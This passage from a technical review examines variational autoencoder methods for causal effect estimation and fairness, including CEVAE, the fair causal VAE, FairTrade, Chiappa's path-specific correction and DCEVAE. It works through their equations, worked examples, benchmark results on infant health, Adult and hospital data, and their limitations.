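The paper's main theorem states that anyone who recovers the joint distribution p(z, x, t, y) also recovers the treatment effect for people with any given features. The proof has two steps. Once we hold z fixed, nothing else confounds T and Y, so observing a treatment and setting it give the same distribution of outcomes. And since the treatment doesn't affect z, setting it leaves p(z | x) unchanged. Together these give

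p(y | x, do(t)) = ∫ p(y | t, x, z) p(z | x) dz.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that we have already recovered a distribution that includes z, which no dataset contains. Louizos and colleagues list cases where this is possible, such as when we have three independent measurements of a categorical confounder. They acknowledge that there is little theory on when a VAE can do it, and that training may stop at a wrong solution even if the right one is available. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) also warn in their survey *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* that bias can remain when the data do not determine the latent variables.

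A VAE can never recover the whole joint distribution. In the linear model, for example, the fit is equally good if we replace z with −z and reverse the signs of its coefficients. The estimated effect of T is still 0.5 after this change. Rissanen and Marttinen therefore ask only whether the estimated effect approaches the true one as the amount of data grows. They prove that it does for the linear case above, if the CEVAE has linear networks and one latent dimension and training finds the best possible ELBO. They also found cases where it does not, which a later section covers.

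The method also needs the correct causal graph. In the linear model, the same covariances imply an effect of 0.5 if X₁ and X₂ are only proxies for a hidden Z, but 1.0, the result of ordinary adjustment, if X₁ and X₂ are themselves the confounders and there is no hidden Z. This matters for fairness because decision-makers often use the recorded proxies directly. If a bank decides loans by last year's income, income is a cause of the treatment, and if it also affects repayment, it is itself a confounder.

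### The first experiments

Louizos and colleagues first tested CEVAE on simulated data with a binary confounder and one very noisy proxy. They compared it with two kinds of logistic regression and a neural network, all of which adjusted directly for the proxy. The competitors' errors did not shrink as the sample grew from 1,000 to 30,000 people, while CEVAE's errors were much smaller. CEVAE needed less data with a binary latent variable than with a five-dimensional continuous one. But the confounding in this simulation is slight. By the paper's equations, the treatment raises the chance of the outcome by 97.4 percentage points, and a raw comparison of treated and untreated people would give 98.6.

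Their second test used 11,984 pairs of same-sex American twins who each weighed less than 2 kilograms at birth. The "treatment" was being the heavier twin, and the outcome was death within a year. The data include both twins, so the true effect is known: 16.4% of the heavier twins died and 18.9% of the lighter twins, a difference of −2.5 points. To imitate an ordinary dataset, the researchers chose at random which twin to hide from each pair, with odds that depended mainly on the length of the pregnancy. They then hid the length and replaced it with three noisy copies, each made of ten yes-or-no entries with some flipped at random.

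When they flipped few entries, CEVAE estimated the average effect slightly less accurately than the other methods. As they flipped more, the other methods became less accurate, while CEVAE's accuracy changed much less. Its error stayed low even when they flipped each entry with a probability of one half. At that rate the copies are pure noise, so they cannot explain the low error. CEVAE may have inferred the length of the pregnancy from the other 45 features, which include a risk factor for early birth, but the competing methods had those features too.

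On a benchmark about home visits to infants, where the data include every confounder, CEVAE's error in estimating individual effects was 2.7, compared with 0.71 for the best method. Rissanen and Marttinen point out that such data do not follow CEVAE's graph, so there is no reason to expect CEVAE to be correct on them.

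## The fair causal VAE, its training and its results

The causal effect VAE would treat a protected attribute such as race as one more proxy for the hidden confounder, like a postcode or an income. In 2019, Madras and colleagues built the fair causal VAE (FCVAE) to treat the protected attribute as a separate confounder instead, and to represent the unmeasured confounders with a latent variable. One trained model can then estimate all three effects defined earlier: the effect of the treatment on the outcome, of the attribute on the treatment, and of the attribute on the outcome.

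### Five equations and two confounders

The structural equations are

Z = f_Z(U_Z)

A = f_A(U_A)

X = f_X(Z, A, U_X)

T = f_T(Z, A, U_T)

Y = f_Y(Z, A, T, U_Y)

with independent background terms. Z and A are both roots, and both affect the features, the treatment and the outcome. The features X affect nothing. They serve only as clues to Z. The joint distribution has one factor for each equation:

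p(A, Z, X, T, Y) = p(A) p(Z) p(X | A, Z) p(T | A, Z) p(Y | A, T, Z)

The model makes Z independent of A, although socioeconomic status, the standard example of a hidden confounder, differs greatly between racial groups. Madras and colleagues argue that Z can be the part of socioeconomic status that does not depend on A. For example, if status is S = 50 − 8A + Z, the networks for features, treatment and outcome can compute S because they all receive both Z and A.

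This is harmless when we estimate the effect of the treatment, because Z and A together still account for S, but it can distort estimates of the effects of A. If the 8-point difference comes from a historical cause of both A and status, switching A would not change a person's status. The model would still lower it by 8 points, and the estimated effect of A would include the consequences of that drop.

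Madras and colleagues mainly compare their model with CVAE-A, an ordinary causal effect VAE with A added to its features. In its graph, A is an effect of Z and has no arrow to T or Y, so an intervention on A would change neither T nor Y. To get an estimate anyway, they flip A in the person's record, run the encoder again and see how the predictions change. This amounts to a prediction for a different person, whose record has the other value of A and whose Z differs in whatever ways usually go with it.

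### Four arms, one of them trained at a time

Z has a ten-dimensional standard normal prior. Neural networks output the means of the features, the probability of treatment, and the mean and variance of the outcome (or its probability, if the outcome is binary).

The treatment and outcome networks use a design called TARNet. Its first layers turn everyone's inputs into a shared representation. The network then splits into arms, one for each value of the variable whose effect we want. The treatment network has an arm for each value of A, and the outcome network has four arms, one for each combination of A and T. In the outcome network, training on a treated person with A = 1 updates only the shared layers and the arm for A = 1 and T = 1.

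The split prevents A and T from getting lost among dozens of other inputs. But each arm learns only from its own group, and a counterfactual requires it to make predictions for someone from the other group. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* that these predictions can be inaccurate for this reason.

The encoder, q(Z | X, A), sees a person's features and protected attribute but not their treatment or outcome. Training maximises the ELBO, summed over everyone in the data:

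E_q[log p(x | z, a) + log p(t | z, a) + log p(y | z, a, t)] − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z))

The training objective has no fairness term. It also has no term for p(A), since A is always observed and the model uses its frequency in the data.

### From a record to a recommended treatment

Once the networks are trained, we can process a person's record as follows:

1. Put the features and the actual value of A into the encoder, and draw ten values of Z.
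2. For each draw, compute the probability of treatment under A = 0 and under A = 1.
3. For each draw, compute the expected outcome from all four arms.
4. Combine these into the three effects for each draw, and average over the draws.
5. Recommend the treatment with the higher expected outcome, given the person's actual A.

Suppose that the draws for a child with A = 1 are all alike, that the probability of treatment is 0.7 under A = 0 and 0.4 under A = 1, and that the four arms predict these outcomes:

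| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 7 | 11 |
| A = 1 | 13 | 17 |

The effect of treatment is 17 − 13 = 4, so the model recommends treating the child. The effect of A on treatment is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. To compute the effect of A on the outcome, we let the treatment respond to A as it did in the past: (0.4 × 17 + 0.6 × 13) − (0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 7) = 14.6 − 9.8 = 4.8. This is the direct advantage of 6 points minus the 1.2 points lost through less frequent treatment.

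Step 1 must come before any switch of A. Madras and colleagues describe this order in words, but their formula for the effect of A on treatment, E[T | do(A = 1), X] − E[T | do(A = 0), X], holds X fixed while A changes. Suppose a test score is X = Z − 10A and caseworkers choose whom to train by Z alone, so that A has no effect on treatment. Someone with A = 1 and a score of 60 has Z = 70. Under do(A = 0), people with a score of 60 have Z = 60, so the formula compares people of different abilities and gives a nonzero effect. If we infer Z = 70 first and then switch A, the effect is correctly zero. Because A is a root of the graph, the formula equals the difference in treatment rates between groups with the same features, which can be computed without a latent variable.

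### The theorem and what the encoder gives up

Madras and colleagues extend the identifiability theorem for the causal effect VAE to their own graph. If we recover the joint distribution of Z, A, X, T and Y, we can also recover the expected outcome under treatment for people with given features and a given value of A:

P(Y | do(T = 1), X, A) = ∫ P(Y | T = 1, X, A, Z) P(Z | X, A) dZ

The proof is the same as before, except that we hold A fixed along with Z. According to the paper, the proofs for the two effects of A are very similar.

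The difficulty is again in the premise. Madras and colleagues say that the features must include a proxy for every confounder. If a confounder has no proxy, the estimates may be wrong, and they call the exact consequences for fairness an open problem. They recommend measuring more proxies. A later section discusses whether a VAE can satisfy the premise even with good proxies.

The simplified encoder creates a problem that the paper does not discuss. Madras and colleagues dropped the treatment and outcome from the encoder's inputs to avoid the two extra networks that the original causal effect VAE needs, and report that performance did not change much. The draws of Z therefore depend only on X and A, so among people with the same X and A, they are unrelated to who got the treatment or who had a good outcome. As a result, training leads the outcome network towards an ordinary regression of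 Y on T, A and a noisy summary of X.

We can see the resulting bias in the linear model with two proxies from the last section, where the true effect is 0.5 and ordinary adjustment for both proxies gives 1.0. An encoder that takes only the proxies as input can at best infer that Z has mean (X₁ + X₂)/3 and variance 1/3. If we draw Z from that distribution and regress the outcome on T and the draw, the coefficient on T is 17/14, or about 1.21. An encoder with a smaller variance could bring the coefficient down towards 1.0, but no lower, however much data we had. An encoder that also takes T and Y as input can reach 0.5, as Rissanen and Marttinen proved for the linear causal effect VAE.

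So a fully trained FCVAE reliably removes hidden confounding only if the features determine Z almost exactly. In that case an analyst could adjust for the features directly.

### The infant health experiment

Testing the three estimates requires knowing what would have happened to each person under a different treatment and with a different protected attribute. Madras and colleagues therefore simulated both cases, using the features of real children from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised American trial of intensive child care and home visits for premature babies with low birth weight.

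The statistician Jennifer Hill had turned the trial into a benchmark in 2011 by deleting the treated children of non-white mothers, so that the treated and untreated groups would no longer be alike. This leaves 747 children, 139 of them treated, with 25 features each, according to *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021). Researchers still test new methods on this benchmark, as in *B-SLIM* (2026).

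Madras and colleagues made the same deletion, but they then discarded the real treatments and simulated new ones. Their protected attribute is the mother's race (white or non-white), so in their version the deletion mainly shrinks one of the two groups they want to compare. They hid the child's birth weight so that it would act as the unmeasured confounder. To make the problem harder, they also removed either the feature most correlated with birth weight (head size) or the top two (head size and weeks born preterm).

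The simulation works like this, with b standing for the child's birth weight in standard deviations from the average:

- **Treatment:** the probability is 0.7 + 0.1b if A = 0 and 0.4 + 0.1b if A = 1.
- **Outcome with treatment:** a weighted sum of the features and birth weight, plus 11.
- **Outcome without treatment:** the exponential of a similar sum, in which each variable is first raised by 0.5.
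- **Effect of A:** 6 points are added to the outcome if A = 1, with or without treatment.

Every outcome also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The weights vary randomly from run to run, and many are zero. The worked example above fits these rules for a child who is average in every respect.

The simulated world differs from the model's graph in two ways. In the simulation, the features affect the outcome directly, whereas in the graph they are only proxies. The features also stay the same when the researchers switch a child's A, although the graph has an arrow from A to X. The experiment therefore does not test pathways such as race → schooling → outcome.

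Two of the three competing methods use plain neural networks with no latent variable. The first is a single network that takes A and T as extra inputs, and the second is a set of four networks, one for each combination of A and T. The third method is CVAE-A. The FCVAE has two versions. FCVAE-1 uses A in the encoder and in reconstructing the features. FCVAE-2 uses A for neither, so its encoder is q(Z | X) and its feature network is p(X | Z). A still affects treatment and outcome in both versions.

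### The measures and the figures

The researchers scored the estimated effects by PEHE, the precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects. Despite its name, it is a measure of error:

PEHE = √E[((r₁ − r₀) − (r̂₁ − r̂₀))²]

Here r₁ and r₀ are a child's true results under the two values of the variable we switch, and the hats mark the model's estimates. If the model misses one child's effect by 3 points and gets a second child's exactly right, the formula gives √(9/2), or about 2.1.

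They scored the recommended treatments by regret (the shortfall from the best possible policy) and by the accuracy gap between the two racial groups, taken as an absolute value. These are the results with only birth weight hidden, averaged over 500 runs, with standard errors (those for A on T round to 0.00):

| Model | Error, A on T | Error, T on Y | Error, A on Y | Regret | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
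| Single network | 0.681 | 4.51 ± 0.13 | 3.28 ± 0.07 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.042 ± 0.002 |
| Four networks | 0.667 | 4.58 ± 0.13 | 3.71 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
| CVAE-A | 0.665 | 3.80 ± 0.10 | 3.04 ± 0.06 | 0.21 ± 0.01 | 0.033 ± 0.001 |
| FCVAE-1 | 0.659 | 3.82 ± 0.11 | 2.88 ± 0.06 | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 0.031 ± 0.001 |
| FCVAE-2 | 0.659 | 3.81 ± 0.11 | 2.78 ± 0.06 | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 0.030 ± 0.001 |

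Treating A as a confounder most clearly improves the estimate of A's effect on the outcome. The error falls from 3.04 for CVAE-A to 2.78 for FCVAE-2, about three times the standard error of the difference if we treat the runs as independent. An error of 2.78 is still large when the direct effect of A is 6 points. The estimate of the treatment's effect on the outcome, which matters most for choosing treatments, does not improve (3.80 against 3.81).

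The column for A on T is of little use for comparing the models. The simulation draws each child's binary treatment at random, so the child's true "effect" is always −1, 0 or 1, while the best possible estimate is about −0.3. Given the simulation's probabilities, even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.66. Both versions of the FCVAE are practically at that limit, and CVAE-A is within 0.01 of it. The effect of A on Y includes any effect through treatment, so the same randomness may inflate the errors in that column too.

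Regret and estimation error can diverge because only some errors change a decision. If a treatment would lower a child's outcome by 20 points and the model estimates a drop of 10, the PEHE rises a lot, but the decision is still right. The FCVAE's regret is about half that of the single network and slightly lower than CVAE-A's. Its accuracy gap is 0.3 percentage points smaller than CVAE-A's. Because the gap is an absolute value, chance differences between the groups keep it above zero even for a policy that treats both equally well.

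With the best proxies removed, the pattern is similar:

| Removed | Model | Error, T on Y | Error, A on Y | Regret | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head size | Single network | 4.30 ± 0.11 | 3.42 ± 0.08 | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.033 ± 0.002 |
| Head size | CVAE-A | 4.05 ± 0.10 | 3.53 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.01 | 0.028 ± 0.001 |
| Head size | FCVAE-2 | 3.99 ± 0.10 | 3.25 ± 0.07 | 0.35 ± 0.01 | 0.027 ± 0.001 |
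| Head size and weeks preterm | Single network | 6.03 ± 0.21 | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.062 ± 0.002 |
| Head size and weeks preterm | CVAE-A | 5.46 ± 0.18 | 4.19 ± 0.10 | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.051 ± 0.002 |
| Head size and weeks preterm | FCVAE-2 | 5.39 ± 0.18 | 3.95 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.047 ± 0.001 |

Without head size, CVAE-A estimated the effect of A on the outcome slightly worse than the single plain network did, so a latent variable alone evidently didn't help with that effect. The single network's error for T on Y was lower than before (4.30 against 4.51), even though the problem was harder. The reason may be that the researchers removed the features before simulating the outcomes, so a removed feature no longer affects the outcome and each difficulty level is a slightly different simulation.

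### Why the version with less use of A did as well

FCVAE-2 does not use A when it infers Z, yet its results were as good as FCVAE-1's or slightly better. To explain this, Madras and colleagues compared how much information each encoder stores, measured by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior. The divergence was 3.50 for FCVAE-1 and 3.53 for FCVAE-2, so access to A added no information to Z. This makes sense, because the treatment and outcome networks receive A separately, so Z does not have to encode it.

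CVAE-A had a divergence of 4.28. The excess of roughly 0.75 is about one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no attribute can carry. Apparently CVAE-A had to store A in Z because the model had no separate place for it. Kim and colleagues explain that this spoils counterfactuals because switching A later in the model does not switch the copy already in Z. Madras and colleagues suspect that the separate arms for A also matter. They did not test the FCVAE without those arms, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the causal graph and how much from the network design.

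The tie has a simpler explanation in the simulation. Switching A never changed a child's features, so modeling A's effect on them brought no benefit. On real data, where A may affect the features, FCVAE-2 could do badly. In the example with X = Z − 10A, it would infer the same Z for everyone who scored 60, and so underestimate Z for those in the group that lost 10 points. The choice between the two versions should depend on whether A affects the features, not on the small difference in the table.

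### How far the experiment supports the model

The experiment supports the claim that representing race separately in the model helps when race directly affects treatment and outcome and an analyst wants to know by how much. The evidence for any broader claim is weak.

The standard errors measure how much the results vary when the simulation and the networks start from different random numbers. All 500 runs use the features of the same few hundred children, so the standard errors don't measure how the model would do on a different population. The simulated effect of A is also unusually simple, since everyone with A = 1 gets the same 6 points under either treatment. The benefit of treatment depends only on the child's features and birth weight, so a perfect policy would not need to use race.

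Curth and van der Schaar found further problems with the benchmark in its usual form. In 100 standard simulations, the spread of the children's individual treatment effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51, so a few extreme runs dominate any average error. The outcomes with and without treatment also depend on the same weighted sum of features, which suits a network with shared layers followed by separate arms. When they changed the simulation so that treatment added a linear term to the outcome, nearly all their rankings of methods reversed.

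Madras and colleagues use almost the same formulas for the outcomes, so the FCVAE's lead over the plain networks, an error of 3.8 against 4.5 for the effect of treatment, is weak evidence that the latent variable corrects for the hidden birth weight. An encoder that never sees treatment or outcome can do little beyond adjusting for the features, as the plain networks also do, and the benchmark favours the FCVAE's architecture. The hidden confounding is also mild, since a child one standard deviation heavier is only 10 percentage points more likely to get the treatment. The most informative comparison would have been a TARNet applied directly to the features and A, without a latent variable, but the experiment did not include one.

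The model also requires the user to know each person's A, both in training and when choosing a treatment, and the experiment assumes this is possible. Even FCVAE-2, whose encoder does not use A, requires it to select the arm of the outcome network. An organisation that does not record race therefore cannot use either version. *Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder* (2021) addresses that situation with a different model. An organisation that does record race may still be unable to use it in individual decisions, because that could count as disparate treatment.

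### Estimating effects is not yet a fair policy

The FCVAE does not enforce any definition of fairness. Its policy picks the treatment with the highest expected outcome for each person, and the researchers measured the accuracy gap afterwards. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, note that the best unrestricted policy will generally not be fair. They train policies under explicit requirements, such as a limit on the difference between the groups' average outcomes.

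One result from Frauen and colleagues applies directly to the FCVAE. If a policy may use the protected attribute, maximising the average outcome across everyone also gives the worse-off group its best possible average, because the choice for one group does not restrict the choice for the other. With perfect estimates, the FCVAE's policy would therefore satisfy this "max-min" version of fairness without any constraint, but it would not satisfy the other versions. Frauen and colleagues assume no hidden confounders, however, so their method does not replace the FCVAE, which is intended to handle them.

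Madras and colleagues sketch two fair policies that they did not test. The first would assess everyone under the same value of A and choose treatments by the outcomes predicted for that value. They say that this respects counterfactual fairness, but it does so only if the model first infers Z using the person's actual A. If the college or employer in our test-score example relabelled a person with A = 1 and a score of 60 as A = 0 without this step, that person's score would still include the 10-point loss.

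Their second sketch divides the effect of A on the outcome into a direct part and a part that runs through treatment, then blocks whichever is unfair. In the worked example, the direct part is 6 points and the part through treatment is −1.2 points. They also suggest using the effect of A on treatment to audit past decisions, and using the predicted counterfactuals to fill in missing data.

Helwegen, Louizos and Forré (2020), in *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models*, took up the step from effects to fairness. One of them, Christos Louizos, had led the work on the original causal effect VAE. They observe that Madras and colleagues do not go on to counterfactual or path-specific fairness, and propose a method called FairTrade that does:

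1. Draw a graph with the protected attribute and a hidden confounder as separate roots.
2. Train a causal effect VAE that follows the graph.
3. Train a second predictor whose inputs contain no information from the unfair pathways.

The first test of the fair causal VAE used the infant health data and the simulation that Madras and colleagues had designed. When the protected attribute A was removed from the second predictor's inputs, the predictions for the two racial groups overlapped, as intended.

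The larger experiment used 94,274 records of people on welfare in the Netherlands, half of whom had received a demand to repay benefits they were not entitled to. The protected attribute was a western or non-western background. Ordinary classifiers predicted who had received a demand with 68% to 69% accuracy. FairTrade reached 66.8%, whether it used all its inputs or all except ethnicity. When it used only the latent variable and the features that ethnicity does not affect, accuracy fell to 58.6%. Guessing would be right half the time, so this restriction removed about half of the predictor's advantage over chance. The gap between the groups in how often the predictor flagged people fell from 5.1 to 2.3 percentage points.

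This is the closest thing to a real-world trial of the approach, but it can't show that the predictor was counterfactually fair. Nobody knows what these people's records would have looked like if their background had been different, and Helwegen and colleagues could check only the groups' selection rates. They also use a municipality's decision to reclaim money as the outcome to predict, and count everyone without such a claim as lawful. If officials investigated some groups more closely than others, the labels, like arrest records, would partly reflect who was investigated.

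Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi (2023), in *BaBE*, question whether decisions should be based on a latent variable that is independent of A. They consider cases in which a decision ought to depend on the hidden variable, such as a patient's true state of health. Hospitals often estimate health from past spending, but black patients spend less when equally ill. Poverty may also have made black patients less healthy, so health is a mediator and differs between the groups. The researchers say that models which treat the protected attribute as a confounder aim to eliminate its effect, which is unsuitable here. A hospital that chose patients by a Z independent of race would ignore a difference in health that it should respond to. The FCVAE's own policy avoids this mistake because it uses both Z and A. The mistake would arise if someone used Z alone as the "fair" version of a patient's record, as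 FairTrade does in its strictest setting.

Treatment in the FCVAE is also a single yes-or-no choice, while a bank that approves a loan then sets its size, length and interest rate. In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measure how these terms would have changed had the borrower belonged to another group, either in total or along the direct path only. They then calculate how often the changed terms would have reversed the outcome, for example from default to repayment. This extends the effect of A on T, and its consequences for Y, to several treatments at once. They estimate these effects with a causal normalizing flow, a different kind of network, and assume there are no hidden confounders.

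Rissanen and Marttinen list the FCVAE among the latent-variable models for which researchers usually leave open whether the estimates approach the true effects as the data grow. They tested the causal effect VAE, on which the FCVAE is based, but not the FCVAE itself.

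## Other autoencoders that remove unfair effects or generate counterfactuals

Chiappa and Gillam's earlier method, latent inference-projection, also uses a VAE, but only to remove effects along unfair pathways. It has a separate latent variable for each feature that needs correcting, and it assumes there are no hidden confounders. The fair causal VAE has one latent variable for everything unmeasured about a person, and it lets its user choose a fair policy.

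### A latent variable for each corrected feature

In the employer's linear model, we could solve an equation for an applicant's background term, switch her attribute and recompute her mark. We may not be able to solve for the term in a neural network, and we can't for a yes-or-no feature such as being married, because many values of the term would give the same answer. Chiappa and Gillam therefore train an encoder to infer a distribution for each term.

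Suppose the attribute A and a measured confounder C affect a first mediator M, a second mediator L and the outcome Y. M also affects L, and both affect Y. The arrows A → Y and A → M are unfair, while A → L is fair. The model adds latent variables H_M and H_L, each with an arrow to its own mediator. For a person with attribute a, where a′ is the baseline value, the steps are:

1. Draw h_M and h_L from the encoder, given the person's a, c, m and l.
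2. Regenerate the first mediator at the baseline: draw m* from p(M | a′, c, h_M).
3. Regenerate the second mediator with the actual attribute and the corrected first mediator: draw l* from p(L | a, c, m*, h_L).
4. Predict the outcome from p(Y | a′, c, m*, l*).
5. Repeat many times (500 on the Adult data) and average the predictions.

The encoder does not receive Y, because new applicants have no outcome yet. All the networks train together, whereas Kusner and colleagues first infer the background terms and then fit a separate predictor. As Helwegen and colleagues point out, the model cannot represent a hidden cause shared by M and L, because each latent variable belongs to one feature.

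### How a wrong model lets the attribute back in

The correction works only if the latent variables contain no information about A. Otherwise, switching A in step 2 leaves information about its old value in h_M. This happens easily when the model's equations are wrong.

Suppose half of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group, and a quarter of each group attended a poorly funded school (C = 1). Such a school costs members of the group 16 points and costs nobody else anything:

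M = 60 − 16AC + e

An analyst who leaves out the product AC will fit the line 62 − 4A − 8C. Whatever the line misses ends up in the inferred background term:

| | Actual average mark | Fitted mark | Added to the background term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, C = 0 | 60 | 62 | −2 |
| A = 0, C = 1 | 60 | 54 | +6 |
| A = 1, C = 0 | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| A = 1, C = 1 | 44 | 50 | −6 |

The correction gives every group member 4 points, including those who lost nothing, and those who lost 16 are still 12 short. The background term now depends on A, since the added part is usually +2 in one group and −2 in the other. Chiappa and Gillam simulated this kind of mismatch and found that a latent variable absorbed the missing term, as the noise had, even with the same prior in both groups.

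Their remedy is to penalise the model during training if the latent variable's distribution differs between the groups. They measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let k(h, h′) be a similarity score that is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k between the groups).

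For example, let k = exp(−(h − h′)²/2) measure the similarity between two latent values, and suppose two women have the values 0 and 1 and two men have 2 and 3. The average similarity is 0.80 within each sex and 0.22 between them, so the MMD is 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.44 = 1.16. If the men also had the values 0 and 1, the MMD would be zero. Training maximises the ELBO minus β times the MMD, where the analyst chooses the weight β.

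The penalty can miss errors because it compares only the groups' overall distributions. If half of each group had attended poorly funded schools, the fitted line would be 64 − 8A − 8C, and the added part would be −4 or +4 equally often in both groups. The MMD would be zero, but the correction would give 8 points to everyone in the group, whether they had lost 16 points or none.

### The Berkeley and Adult results

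The Berkeley test appears only in the 2018 preprint. Chiappa and Gillam altered the admissions data to favour men, to ensure there was a direct path from sex to the decision. A predictor that used department and sex was right 71.6% of the time. One that used department alone was right 67.9% of the time, which was the target for a fair predictor. Their method reached 67.1%. The department needed no correction, but they passed it through a latent variable anyway to see how much information this would lose.

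The shortfall of 0.8 points is about eight of the 1,026 applicants in the test set, which could easily be due to chance. We would expect this result if the method had removed the direct path and kept nearly everything else. It doesn't prove this, since a worse predictor that still used sex a little could have had the same accuracy.

On the Adult data, they treated the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through marital status as unfair. The preprint gives these figures at four points in training:

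| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | MMD for marital status (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.88% | 81.66% | 610.85 |
| 8,000 | 82.85% | 80.21% | 6.73 |
| 15,000 | 82.71% | 79.41% | 2.97 |
| 20,000 | 80.60% | 73.98% | 3.19 |

The researchers switched on the penalty only after 5,000 steps. The 81.66% therefore comes from a model whose latent variable still differed greatly between men and women, so it shouldn't count as a fair result. The next two rows are better candidates for one. By the last row, the method did no better than a dummy classifier, according to the preprint, although the MMD was no lower than at 15,000 steps.

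The conference version of Chiappa and Gillam's paper, which appeared in 2019 under Chiappa's name alone, drops the Berkeley test and varies β instead. Accuracy on Adult fell from 81.2% with no penalty to 73.4% at β = 10,000. Chiappa considers the accuracy at β = 5,000, about 78%, to be fair because the histograms of the latent variables looked similar for women and men. The uncorrected model had 82.7%. The fairness correction thus lowers accuracy by about 3 points in one version and 5 in the other, depending on a judgment about when the distributions are close enough. On a German credit dataset, accuracy was 76.0% at every β, and the latent variables hardly differed between the sexes even without a penalty.

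The conference version also explains why Nabi and Shpitser's constrained model had only 72% accuracy on Adult. In Chiappa's replication, the unfair effect was an odds ratio of 3.64. Accuracy was 73.8% with a limit of 3.7, which is too high to constrain the model, and 73.4% with a strict limit of 1.05. Nearly all of the lost accuracy therefore came from averaging out the mediators.

Helwegen and colleagues leave the MMD penalty and every other fairness term out of their own causal model because such terms could distort the causal estimates. A model trained to remove one effect might compensate by exaggerating another that isn't penalized. In their plots, the latent variable appeared independent of ethnicity even without a penalty, although a plot can't rule out a subtle dependence.

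### Predicting hospital stays and deaths

Counterfactual fairness can forbid even a perfect prediction, which is a problem for a hospital that needs to predict accurately, for everyone, which patients will die. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a weaker requirement, individual equalized counterfactual odds. A patient's prediction must stay the same when we switch their protected attribute, but only if their outcome would also have stayed the same.

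For example, suppose a black patient stays in hospital for nine days. The predictions for him as a black patient and as a white patient must match if he would also have had a long stay as a white patient, but they may differ if he would have gone home after four days. As with equalised odds, a perfect predictor always meets this criterion, even if he stayed longer because the staff treated him worse. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that past discrimination may have biased the recorded outcomes.

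They tested the idea on 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospital from 2010 onwards. Each record had up to 368,117 yes-or-no entries for past diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and so on. At midnight on the day of admission, the models predicted whether a patient would stay at least seven days (20.1% did) or die in hospital (2.3% did). Race or ethnicity, gender and age served in turn as the protected attribute.

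The researchers first trained a VAE in which the attribute and a latent variable jointly produce the record and the outcome. They replaced the usual KL term with an MMD term, because ordinary VAEs sometimes learn to ignore the latent variable. A second MMD term made its distribution similar in every group. They then used the VAE to simulate each patient with a different attribute, and trained a predictor to minimise the sum of three terms:

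- its error on the real patients;
- its error on the simulated patients, times a weight;
- the squared difference in log-odds between each real patient and their simulated counterpart, counted only when the two have the same outcome, times another weight.

The third term is the fairness penalty. These are the results for race and ethnicity. The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not, and unfairness is the average of the third term before weighting:

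| Weight of the penalty | Long stay: ranking score | Long stay: unfairness | Death: ranking score | Death: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.851 | – | 0.893 | – |
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.0011 | 0.820 | 0.0046 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.00002 | 0.800 | 0.000001 |

Without the penalty, changing black patients to any other group lowered their predicted risk of a long stay on average, even when the simulated outcome was the same. Changing other patients to black raised it. The penalty removed most of these differences with almost no loss of accuracy.

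Predictions of death worsened more, only partly because of the penalty. With the penalty's weight at zero, the ranking score had already dropped from 0.893 to 0.859, and a measure that depends more on finding the few patients who die had dropped from 0.267 to 0.193. The second measure was still 0.194 at a weight of 10. Training partly on simulated patients may explain the drops at a weight of zero, since a VAE is unlikely to reproduce such a rare outcome well.

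The unfairness columns come from patients simulated by the same VAE that supplied the training data. Pfohl and colleagues state that their predictor is fair only within this learned model and could be unfair in reality even if the model fits the data perfectly.

### What the attribute causes and what merely accompanies it

Making the latent variable independent of A causes trouble when the groups differ for reasons that A did not cause. Suppose members of one group (A = 1) are on average 10 years younger than everyone else because of a recent wave of migration, and annual pay in thousands is

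pay = 20 + 0.5 × age − 3A.

Switching someone's group, A, should change their pay by 3 but not their age. A VAE whose single latent variable must have the same distribution in both groups can reproduce the age gap only by making age depend on A. Switching A then changes the person's age by 10 years and their pay by 8. Without that requirement, the latent variable can store a copy of A, as CVAE-A's apparently did, and switching A may change pay by less than 3, or not at all.

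Kim and colleagues built the disentangled causal effect VAE (DCEVAE) to avoid both errors. The analyst sorts the features into X_d, which A affects, and X_r, which it does not. In their example, a woman who attended a women's college would have gone elsewhere had she been a man, so the college belongs to X_d. Her year of birth would be the same, so it belongs to X_r. Each set has its own latent variable, and the decoder is

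p(x_d, x_r, y | a, z_d, z_r) = p(x_d | a, z_d) p(x_r | z_r) p(y | a, z_d, z_r).

The model allows Z_r to be correlated with A but requires Z_d to be uncorrelated with it. To generate a counterfactual, we infer Z_r and Z_d from the person's record, switch A, and regenerate X_d and Y while keeping X_r fixed. In the pay example, age belongs to X_r, so the model can find the correct effect of 3. The split between X_r and X_d resembles the split between confounders and mediators in the standard fairness model, and the analyst doesn't need to specify the causal arrows within either set.

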